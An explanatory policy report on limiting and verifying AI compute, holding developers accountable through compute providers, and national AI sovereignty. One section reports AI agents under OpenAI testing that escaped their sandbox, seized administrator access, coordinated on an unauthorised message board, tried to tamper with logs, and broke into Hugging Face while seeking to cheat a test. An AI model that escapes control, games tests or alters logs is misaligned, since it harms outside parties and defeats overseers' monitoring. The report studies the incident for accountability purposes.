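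That exemption also shows how a cap could entrench whoever leads. A company that trained a model above the limit before the rules began could keep selling it, while a new rival could not legally train a comparable model. States face a similar problem. If a treaty froze each country's share of chips, China would stay far behind the United States, and if it set the same limit for everyone, the United States would give up its lead. Each side therefore has a reason to reject the version the other would prefer. MIRI's team judges the risk of a harmful and lasting concentration of power under a Halt to be medium, but the risks of war, misuse and loss of control to be low.

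### Finding the chips

Verifying a cap involves three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding the chips that already exist, and checking that known chips are used within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think the first and last are feasible with enough political will. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap gets lower.

A chip registry would track each new AI chip through testing, packaging and installation in a data centre. Seven of the eight proposals include one. It is practical because so few companies are involved. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Production and sales records can show how many chips exist and who bought them, but they can miss chips diverted on the way to the buyer.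 An agreement would have to make the companies share these records and would have to cover China's chip makers too. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track, a demanding condition for a country trying to build its own supply chain.

A registry that starts now would also have to account for the chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But investigators who know who owns a chip don't always know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was never meant to include small sites, covers only 15% of the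 chips.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building its size. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this single study for their estimate of what satellites can detect, and note that intelligence agencies may do better.

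The caps that inspectors can check depend on how small a site they can find. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed caps if its chips ran at half their peak speed.

| Size of site | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
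| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |

A developer trying to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year would need a site that is hard to hide, but a site that fits inside a shipping container could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in eight months. The strictest caps would slow AI the most, but they are also the hardest to check. Like a threshold, a cap would also have to fall as algorithms improve, and smaller sites, which satellites are more likely to miss, could then break it.

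Electricity records can help narrow the search, because a data centre draws a large, steady load day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so someone has to visit the sites that the records identify. A data centre that draws only 0.1 megawatts is hard to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a foreign government may refuse to allow.

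All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could completely rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

### Inspections, declarations and whistleblowers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can monitor how the chips are used. Under the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, owners would move their chips to sites where inspectors would have continuous access and tamper-proof cameras. Instruments outside the chips would measure power use and network traffic. Some proposals add controls built into the chips themselves. If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, they could have its power cut off.

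Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, but nobody has tried it on AI data centres. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, objections based on national sovereignty, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Inspections do have precedents. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used that power, so it is uncertain how such a right would work between rivals.

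A cheaper way to check limits on compute is to have owners declare their chips and describe each large training run. Inspectors could then rerun part of the work to see whether it matched the description. Scher also suggests that AI companies regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions confirming that no banned research is under way. An owner could leave a site out of a declaration, but if an investigator later found it, the false declaration would be evidence that the owner meant to hide it.

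Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras and satellites cannot, including the purpose of a secret project. Scher puts them first among his methods for exposing such projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could copy this scheme without waiting for new technology, and could offer asylum to informants and their families. This approach would work less well for small projects, because they employ few people who could come forward. There may be even fewer if AI systems take over most of the research, as Scher expects.

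Scher lists 28 possible methods and says some are not ready to use. One of the less developed methods is to have an AI system review all of a company's code for banned research. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Existing code-review tools mostly look for bugs and security flaws.

Together, these methods could probably verify compliance with a high cap among states that accepted inspections. They would be much less reliable for a low cap, or in a state that refused inspections. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to a breach, a question Koopmanschap and Barten leave for later research.

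### The calls to slow down in 2026

Support for slowing AI grew inside the industry during 2026. In July, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators may catch a dangerous model early, but they don't limit the compute a company can use. Coordination on pace might lead to such a limit if companies or governments agreed on one.

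Some politicians want to go further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was sharing an essay published on 22 November by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, which warned that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. President Trump, by contrast, has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, which he prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI.

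### What the United States and China have agreed

Any worldwide limit would need both the United States and China to take part. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September. Before it, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

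The U.S. and Chinese governments then published nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on compute, a chip registry or inspections. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

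On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing good practice could help with safety oversight, but it would not slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". This was a notable change for a president who had resisted AI regulation, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

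Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This understanding covers how armed forces use AI and would allow both countries to train models of any size. VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how it would work.

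The US acted alone in imposing that month's firmest restriction on compute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Unlike a mutual cap, this leaves American developers free to use as much compute as they can get. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry said that the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at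 the G20 summit in Florida.

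## How can compute providers help hold AI developers and users to account?

Accountability concerns what happens after somebody has acted, whereas limits on compute are meant to prevent harm. Suppose a customer rents a thousand AI chips and runs a model that breaks into a hospital's records. Holding that customer to account means deciding who must answer for the break-in, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequence. The compute provider can help most with the evidence, because it knows which account used the chips and who paid for them. It can also impose one consequence by cutting off the customer's access. But it can't replace the court or regulator that hears the customer's explanation and judges it.

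The danger of an act is separate from how easily it can be traced. If a company releases a dangerous model under its own name, everyone knows who is responsible, but that doesn't undo the damage. A student who rents a few chips under a false name to build a poetry generator endangers nobody, but nobody could find them if someone complained.

### The four roles of a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers to banks and airlines, which already carry out some checks for the state. An airline keeps passenger lists, checks identities and refuses to let certain people board. The paper gives compute providers four such roles. As securers, they protect buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals or disrupts a model. As record keepers, they store information about customers and their use of chips. As verifiers, they check who customers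 are and whether their claims are true. As enforcers, they limit or withdraw access to compute.

Security mostly serves safety, and according to the paper, providers' usual measures can stop opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. Providers' other roles contribute more directly to accountability. A record keeper may only have to store usage data until an investigator asks for it, whereas a verifier has to compare the data with what the customer says. For example, if a developer claimed it had no large training run to report because it had trained several small models, the provider could check whether the pattern of chip use fits that claim.

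A provider can enforce rules by slowing a customer's access, stopping one job or closing the account. A government could also forbid providers to supply chips for a run above a threshold until the developer proves it has notified the authorities. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification. The police may have evidence that the provider lacks, and some breaches warrant a different penalty, such as a fine. They also suggest an appeals process, which would matter a great deal to a developer whose whole business depends on rented chips.

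### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Providers already collect a lot of information to send bills, prevent fraud and keep their machines running. The table summarises the paper's account of this information.

| Information | Examples | What it helps establish | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank details, internet address | Who the customer is | Often |
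| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | The kind of job and its size | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
| Measurements of the chips | How busy the processors and memory are | The kind of job and its size | Yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
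| Code and data | The model, the training text | What the job actually does | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Even the first four kinds of information can be commercially sensitive, because they could reveal that a developer is about to finish a large model, and some of the biggest providers build competing models themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the details and share them with the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This protects the customer's information from the government more than from the provider, so a contract or law would also have to stop the provider's own AI teams from using it.

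Identity verification is the most familiar method. Providers often hold customers' legal names, identity documents, tax numbers and bank details, but a customer can fake many of these. A genuine company can also hide who controls it. Banks address this with "enhanced due diligence", which may include commissioning an intelligence report on the real owner of a risky client. Compute providers could afford to do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. This would probably work against careless customers, but less well against a state-backed group with money and good forgeries.

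Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. According to the paper, a frontier training run in 2024 would probably use tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, send data between them in recognisable patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A provider could write simple rules based on these signs or train a program to recognise them.

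In 2022, classifiers reached 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but they were telling ten types of model apart, which is a different task from identifying a training run that the law covers. The researchers in such studies had also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low for a classifier. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the customer must report, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag nine or ten of the training runs but also about 50 jobs that need no report, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues would therefore combine classification with customers' own declarations, and have staff follow up doubtful cases before anyone reports them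 to a regulator.

The signs that distinguish training from ordinary use also change as training methods change. OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026 describes training runs in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could use a browser, and at least one run had internet access. A classifier that relies on low internet traffic to identify training could mistake such a run for ordinary use. A customer might also disguise a training run, though the loss of efficiency could be expensive when the run costs tens of millions of dollars.

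Compute accounting means estimating how much computing a customer has used. A provider can make the same hardware-based estimate as a developer, using the number of chips and hours of use from its billing records and an assumed utilization rate for the chips.

Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. That looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough if the peak is the H100's usual 989 trillion operations per second. Either way, few customers rent that many chips.

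A provider can get a more precise figure for the compute used from counters inside the chips, or a rougher one from power draw, which isn't proportional to the work done. All these figures are upper limits on the size of any single training run, because the customer may have divided the compute among many small jobs. Providers can therefore use them to rule out a large training run more easily than to prove one. A customer who rented only 1,000 H100s for 90 days can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations on those chips, while one who rented 40,000 for the same period may or may not have done so.

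None of these methods can show which model ran, what data went into it or whether the developer carried out a promised safety test, because that would require access to the customer's code and data. A newer approach, confidential computing, uses hardware to prove a particular fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. At the time of the paper, nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in commercial use.

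### Customers who split their work and developers who own their chips

A customer could train a model partly with one provider and then move it to another, so that neither sees a run above the threshold. In banking, splitting a large transaction to avoid an automatic report is called structuring. Heim and colleagues doubt that splitting training runs would work for frontier models. Each new generation has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for existing models, the developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply compute on that scale.

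This reasoning holds for very large runs but not for those slightly above the threshold. A developer who wants 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs only two providers to stay below 10^26 with each. Providers could make this harder by recording computing speed as well as total operations. A customer running 38,000 H100s at once is working at the pace of a reportable run, even if it leaves after a month. Providers could also pool their information, but antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging details about customers.

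Developers with their own data centres are harder to hold to account this way, because a compute provider is a useful check only if it is independent of the developer. Google and Meta, for example, train models on their own chips. Close financial ties, such as those between OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, also weaken a provider's independence, because a provider that profits from its customer's progress has a reason to overlook a breach.

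Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to in-house compute and add direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and perhaps licences for providers. These measures are sensible, but the regulator would again have to do much of the checking, and one of the main reasons for using providers was to reduce its work.

### From the KYC proposal to the American rule

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim drew on bank regulation to propose a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for customers who use very large amounts of compute. They thought the scheme would need international coordination, because customers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. They suggested a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

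The US took up part of the idea in Executive Order 14110, which directed the government to make American compute providers report foreign customers who used their services to train frontier models. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out how this would work in a proposed rule on foreign customers' misuse of American cloud services. The rule also drew on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers.

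As a result, the proposal combined a narrow duty on AI with a very broad duty to check customers' identities. Providers would have had to verify every foreign customer, however little they rented, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The rule would have covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the definition also included proxy services and systems that look up website addresses. The law firm also lists internal and outside audits among the requirements, with civil and criminal penalties for breaches.

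Under the proposed rule, a provider would have had to report any transaction it knew of with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and the government could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have avoided the duty simply by refusing to look. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal left the technical definition of such a model for the Secretary of Commerce to publish later, so providers could not yet tell which customers to watch.

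Critics objected to the broad part in particular. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but said the proposed methods would be ineffective. Others worried about privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. Checks on every foreign customer would also burden small providers most, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost, and this could drive more business to the largest companies. Heim and colleagues avoid much of this by covering only providers and customers with enough compute for frontier AI, and they suggest that public agencies help make the necessary tools available to everyone.

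The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The rule lost part of its basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Two months later, it was still only a proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. It is unclear what the department has done with it since. The identity checks have a separate basis in the 2021 order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as directing the Secretary to propose KYC requirements.

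Compute providers have few duties specific to AI in 2026. The EU AI Act and AI laws in California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on model developers. Providers must obey general laws, such as those on personal data and child abuse images, and EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy performance. US export controls also restrict Chinese customers' access to rented chips, but they serve a different purpose. When an American developer rents chips from an American provider, the provider keeps records mainly for its own business reasons.

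### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Investigators have since reconstructed the agents' conduct in great detail, so the case shows how much good records can help in holding AI developers and users to account.

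Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July but did not know who was behind it. Its log of more than 17,000 events showed that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI had to identify whose agent it was. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files in an account at an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) made its role public the next day.

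Several organisations' records contributed to the reconstruction.

| Record | Who held or recovered it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | What the intruder did on its systems |
| The agents' logs from a code sandbox | Recovered by Hugging Face | The sequence of commands |
| Files in an outside storage account | The storage service, with copies preserved by OpenAI | The link between the two companies' investigations |
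| Security alerts and saved server storage | OpenAI | Activity inside OpenAI before and after the attack |
| Transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions | OpenAI | Which models took part, and what they were trying to do |

The sandbox logs were especially useful. Hugging Face's forensic account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which investigators matched with Hugging Face's own platform logs. But only OpenAI's transcripts could show that the agents acted as they did because they were looking for a way to cheat on the test.

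Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents themselves tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors ultimately see. If a future attempt succeeded, a copy held by someone else would be very valuable, which is an argument for requiring compute providers to keep records.

In this case, however, OpenAI's account of how it traced the attack uses evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face, but none from the companies that rent OpenAI chips. Those companies' records would probably have added little about the agents' conduct. A large test looks much like ordinary inference, and power readings can't show whether an agent is solving a puzzle or breaking into a company. A provider might have noticed unexpected internet traffic, but only if it knew the test was supposed to be offline.

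The provider's customer records would have mattered more if the operator had stayed silent, because investigators could have traced an internet address to a provider and asked who was renting the machines. The American rule proposed in 2024 would not have helped, since its duties concerned foreign customers and OpenAI is an American company.

OpenAI answered for the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledging that its models had broken out of their controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report also describes the company's own mistakes. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it, then resumed its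 cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. From these and other data, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

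That was unusually open for an AI company, but OpenAI chose the investigators and set the limits of their work. It asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the missed warnings of May and June, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the period when its staff's decisions are most open to criticism.

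OpenAI also largely decided the consequences. It stopped training and running the model that had done most of the damage, restricted access to copies of it and promised closer monitoring. It also said it would clarify who has authority to halt a test when a model misbehaves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement, which could lead to consequences that OpenAI does not control. METR and Redwood could publish criticism but could not impose a penalty.

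METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A compute provider may store much of this material, but it normally can't read it without the customer's permission or a legal order. A regulator that wanted a full explanation would therefore need the power to demand it from the developer.

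## What does national AI autonomy mean, and which states have it?

A regulator outside the United States may struggle to get such an explanation from OpenAI, because the company and its largest compute providers are American. Concern about this dependence has made national AI autonomy, or "AI sovereignty", a policy goal in the European Union, India, Brazil and many other places. The term can mean making AI without foreign help, applying domestic law to it, or having access to it that no single supplier can cut off. A state may achieve one of these without the others.

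### Self-sufficiency, legal authority and assured access

A self-sufficient country could make its own chips, house them in its own data centres and train its own models on them. No country can do all of this at the frontier without imports. The United States comes closest, but it still depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. As the commentator ciphertalk points out in the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*, China also dominates the supply of minerals that chip makers need, such as gallium and germanium.

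Legal authority is the power to make rules for AI and get companies to obey them. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, from Queensland University of Technology in Australia, calls this "policy sovereignty" and contrasts it with inheriting another country's export controls or safety rules by default. A government can have this power without a chip industry. The EU can fine American developers because they want to sell to Europeans, but developers might stop offering their products in a small country that tried the same.

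Assured access is a more modest aim. The state still uses foreign chips and models, but it signs contracts with several suppliers and keeps some capacity of its own so that it can carry on if one supplier withdraws. This is not strictly autonomy, since a foreign supplier can still cut off the best service, but it gives the state time and a substitute if that happens.

Experts at a workshop held on 17 June 2026 by Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thought this third aim was closest to what governments want. Stanford's memo from the workshop, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), says that self-sufficiency is widely seen as unfeasible and that a better name for the goal would be "AI agency", which it defines as "a country's ability to execute choices in line with national interests". The memo is sometimes vague about who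 wants what, and it gives no count of governments. It describes the participants as coming from civil society, industry and academia, so it is evidence of informed opinion rather than a survey of states.

The term "AI agency" was already in use in Australia, where the Tech Policy Design Institute had proposed it as a replacement for "AI sovereignty", according to ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025). The institute defined it as a nation's capacity to keep access, control, choice and leverage across the whole AI industry. *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the institute later measured Australia against this definition and found very high agency in eight of 103 capabilities, including critical minerals and medical data.

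Leverage is the hardest of the four to measure. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* concludes that Australia's minerals do not yet give it the bargaining power it needs with the United States. A resource gives a country leverage only if others want it and can't easily buy it elsewhere. The Stanford memo adds that a country may be able to use the threat of withholding supply only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

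### The geography of AI compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent from large cloud companies. These companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, so the researchers counted "cloud regions", groups of connected data centres that customers choose between when renting. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to record which of five types of Nvidia chip each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts to check and explain the results.

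They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. The researchers then grouped countries by what their chips could best be used for. "Compute North" countries had the H100 or the older A100, which are suited to training. "Compute South" countries had only the V100, a 2017 model more useful for inference, and "Compute Desert" countries had none of the chips. By the paper's count, 17 countries are in the North and 13 in the South, so most of the world's countries are in the Desert.

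The United States had eight of the nine regions with H100s, and the Netherlands had the ninth. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 compared with 22), but most of them offered V100s and none offered H100s, which American export controls kept out.

These labels describe what customers could rent in a country, which can differ a lot from the country's importance to AI. Taiwan, for example, was in the Compute South even though it is home to TSMC. The census counted a region with a few A100s the same as one with thousands, and it left out Google's own chips and private clusters such as Meta's. The experts thought that American regions probably had more chips of each type than regions elsewhere, so counting the chips would probably show a wider gap.

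In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) expanded their census to nine providers with about 70% of the global market by adding three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries were equipped for training and nine only for inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the number of countries as 32.

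In the new census, Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only African one. The earlier census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The two censuses evidently differ in more than the number of providers, so the rise from 101 regions to 132 is a poor measure of growth. The shortage is real, though, and The Decoder describes Kenyan start-ups whose staff work at night because renting computers overseas is cheaper then.

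### Location, ownership and chips

The first study focused mostly on where the chips were, on the reasoning that a state can best impose its rules on machines in its own territory. In the second, Hawkins and her colleagues examined three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

The European Union looks strong at the first level and weak at the second. It had 27 of the 132 regions with AI chips, slightly more than the United States (26) or China (22). But American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder. So non-European companies must have run at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions, and American companies must have run at least 61 regions outside the United States. At the third level, Nvidia supplied most of the chips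 everywhere.

The United Kingdom shows how the answer changes for a single country. The table uses the 2023 census, which gives figures for each country.

| Level | Question | Answer for the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Does the country have AI chips on its soil? | Yes: two cloud regions offered A100s, which placed it in the Compute North |
| Ownership | Do British companies own those data centres? | No: the owners were American or Chinese |
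| Chips | Do British companies supply the chips? | No: the A100 is an Nvidia product |

The second answer had to be no, because that census covered only American and Chinese providers. But other Oxford researchers reached much the same view in evidence to Parliament. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* quotes Amro Awad, an associate professor, as saying that foreign cloud companies own and operate the great majority of Britain's AI computing. They run it through a "control plane", the software that allocates machines and controls who may use them. He warned that the servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

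Hawkins and colleagues say the most relevant level depends on what a government wants. Location matters if it needs fast connections or wants inspectors to be able to enter the data centre. Ownership matters more if it fears being cut off, because a cloud company can lock out a customer within minutes. Dependence on a foreign chip maker usually causes trouble more slowly, since chips already in the country normally keep working after sales stop. Attracting data centres also has local drawbacks, as they take up land and use a lot of water and electricity.

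Hawkins and colleagues say that the highest level of compute sovereignty, judged by ownership, requires data centres on a country's territory that its own companies own. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met that test. This is probably an undercount, because the census left out small local companies. In Australia, for example, these include Macquarie Government, Vault Cloud and AUCyber, which QUT's article lists as computing under Australian control. They may be too small to train a frontier model but large enough to keep a government department running.

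### Why a data centre at home may still be under foreign law

International law recognises several grounds for a state's authority, and two matter most here. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Germany is therefore subject to German law because it is in Germany, and also to American law because Microsoft is an American company.

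The best-known law of the second kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It requires American providers that receive a valid legal order to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. The reach of China's National Intelligence Law also depends on the provider rather than the data's location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. In June 2025 a representative of Microsoft France told the French Senate that the company could not guarantee to keep data out of reach of the American authorities, ciphertalk reports.

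The CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data, though people often cite it for other fears about American cloud companies. The US government would need another power, such as export controls or sanctions, to switch off a foreign customer's computing. The two dangers also call for different defences. A hospital can protect its files from a foreign court order by encrypting them with a key that the cloud company never sees, but encryption would not restore the hospital's access if the company closed its account.

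Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far this second kind of authority extends. They gathered public information on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment, and recorded each operator's nationality. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough stand-in for computing power.

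| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

Companies from other foreign countries ran most of the remaining projects, but these were worth very little. Among projects said to involve AI, the American share of investment was higher, at 56%.

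The large unidentified group makes the 48% uncertain. American companies operate about three quarters of the projects outside that group, by value. That is probably too high, since a famous American operator is more likely to appear in the news than a local one. The search method may also have inflated the American share. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", giving partnerships with large companies as an example. They checked the results by hand, but this wording may have turned up more foreign partnerships than a neutral question would have. Information on China was scarce, and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before some of the largest recent projects.

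Even with these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that a government can pay for a "sovereign" data centre and still leave it open to another state's orders. The United States could also use American operators to regulate chips that have already left the country, which export controls can't easily do once a sale is complete.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control. Suppose the US government ordered an American company to close a data centre in Germany and a German court ordered it to keep the site open. The company would have to disobey one of the orders. Germany could send police to the building, but the company's headquarters, and perhaps the software that runs the site, would be in the United States. The American order would probably win in the short run if the company could carry it out remotely. The outcome would also depend on how much business the company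 stood to lose in Germany and on any agreement between the two governments.

### "Sovereignty" for sale

Some critics think the word "sovereignty" mostly helps companies sell products. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that firms now offer "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and worry that the sellers will end up deciding what sovereignty means. The political scientist Stephen Krasner had already distinguished four meanings that states give the word: control over what crosses their borders, effective authority at home, freedom from outside rule, and recognition by other states. A supplier can offer whichever of these is easiest to deliver. For example, storing data inside a country helps the state control what crosses its borders, but does little to address the objections of South Koreans to OpenAI's GPT-4 describing the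 ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed.

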